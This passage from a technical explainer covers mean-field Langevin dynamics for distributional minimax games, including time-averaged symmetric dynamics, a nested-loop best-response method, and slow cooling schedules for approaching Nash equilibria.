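*Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems* (Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to both populations. Each agent descends a weighted average of its cost over the opponents' whole history, where the weights may favour recent or early times. The time-averaged densities converge to the equilibrium.

Averaging alone would make the cycling worse. In the game f = xy without noise, agents who respond to the plain average of the past react too late, and the means spiral outwards roughly like e^(√(2t)). As before, the benefit comes from adding noise. At time t, the average landscape changes only at a rate of order 1/t, so the agents eventually have time to settle into their best noisy response to it. Their history then follows a slowed-down version of the best-response flow.

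This requires each agent to know what slope its opponents' past actions would have produced at the action it uses now, so it must remember their behaviour or have a model of its own costs. It can't just average the slopes it observed in the past, because it observed them at other actions.

Kim and colleagues also have a method that aims directly at best responses, with one loop of calculations inside another. According to *Convergence of MFL-SDA for Distributional Minimax Optimization* (2025), its outer loop converges exponentially without averaging the results. The method suits a computer solving for an equilibrium better than it suits two populations actually playing the game.

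### Cooling schedules

All these methods converge to the equilibrium of the noisy game, which differs from a Nash equilibrium for the payoff f. To approach the Nash equilibrium, one can start with strong noise and gradually reduce it. Lu studied such a schedule in the 2023 work on two speeds. Lu and Monmarché (2025) also studied one in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, alongside averaged gradients and for games with more than two sides.

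Cooling has to be very slow. The time to cross a barrier of height B grows like e^(B/σ), so the noise level σ can fall only to about B/ln t by time t without leaving agents stuck in the wrong valley. In the cycling game, where the barrier has height ¾, σ can reach 0.1 only after about 1,800 units of time and 0.05 only after about 3.3 million. Every agent must also follow the same schedule. An engineer can impose this on simulated players, but people whose noise consists of their own mistakes can't choose to reduce them at a prescribed rate.
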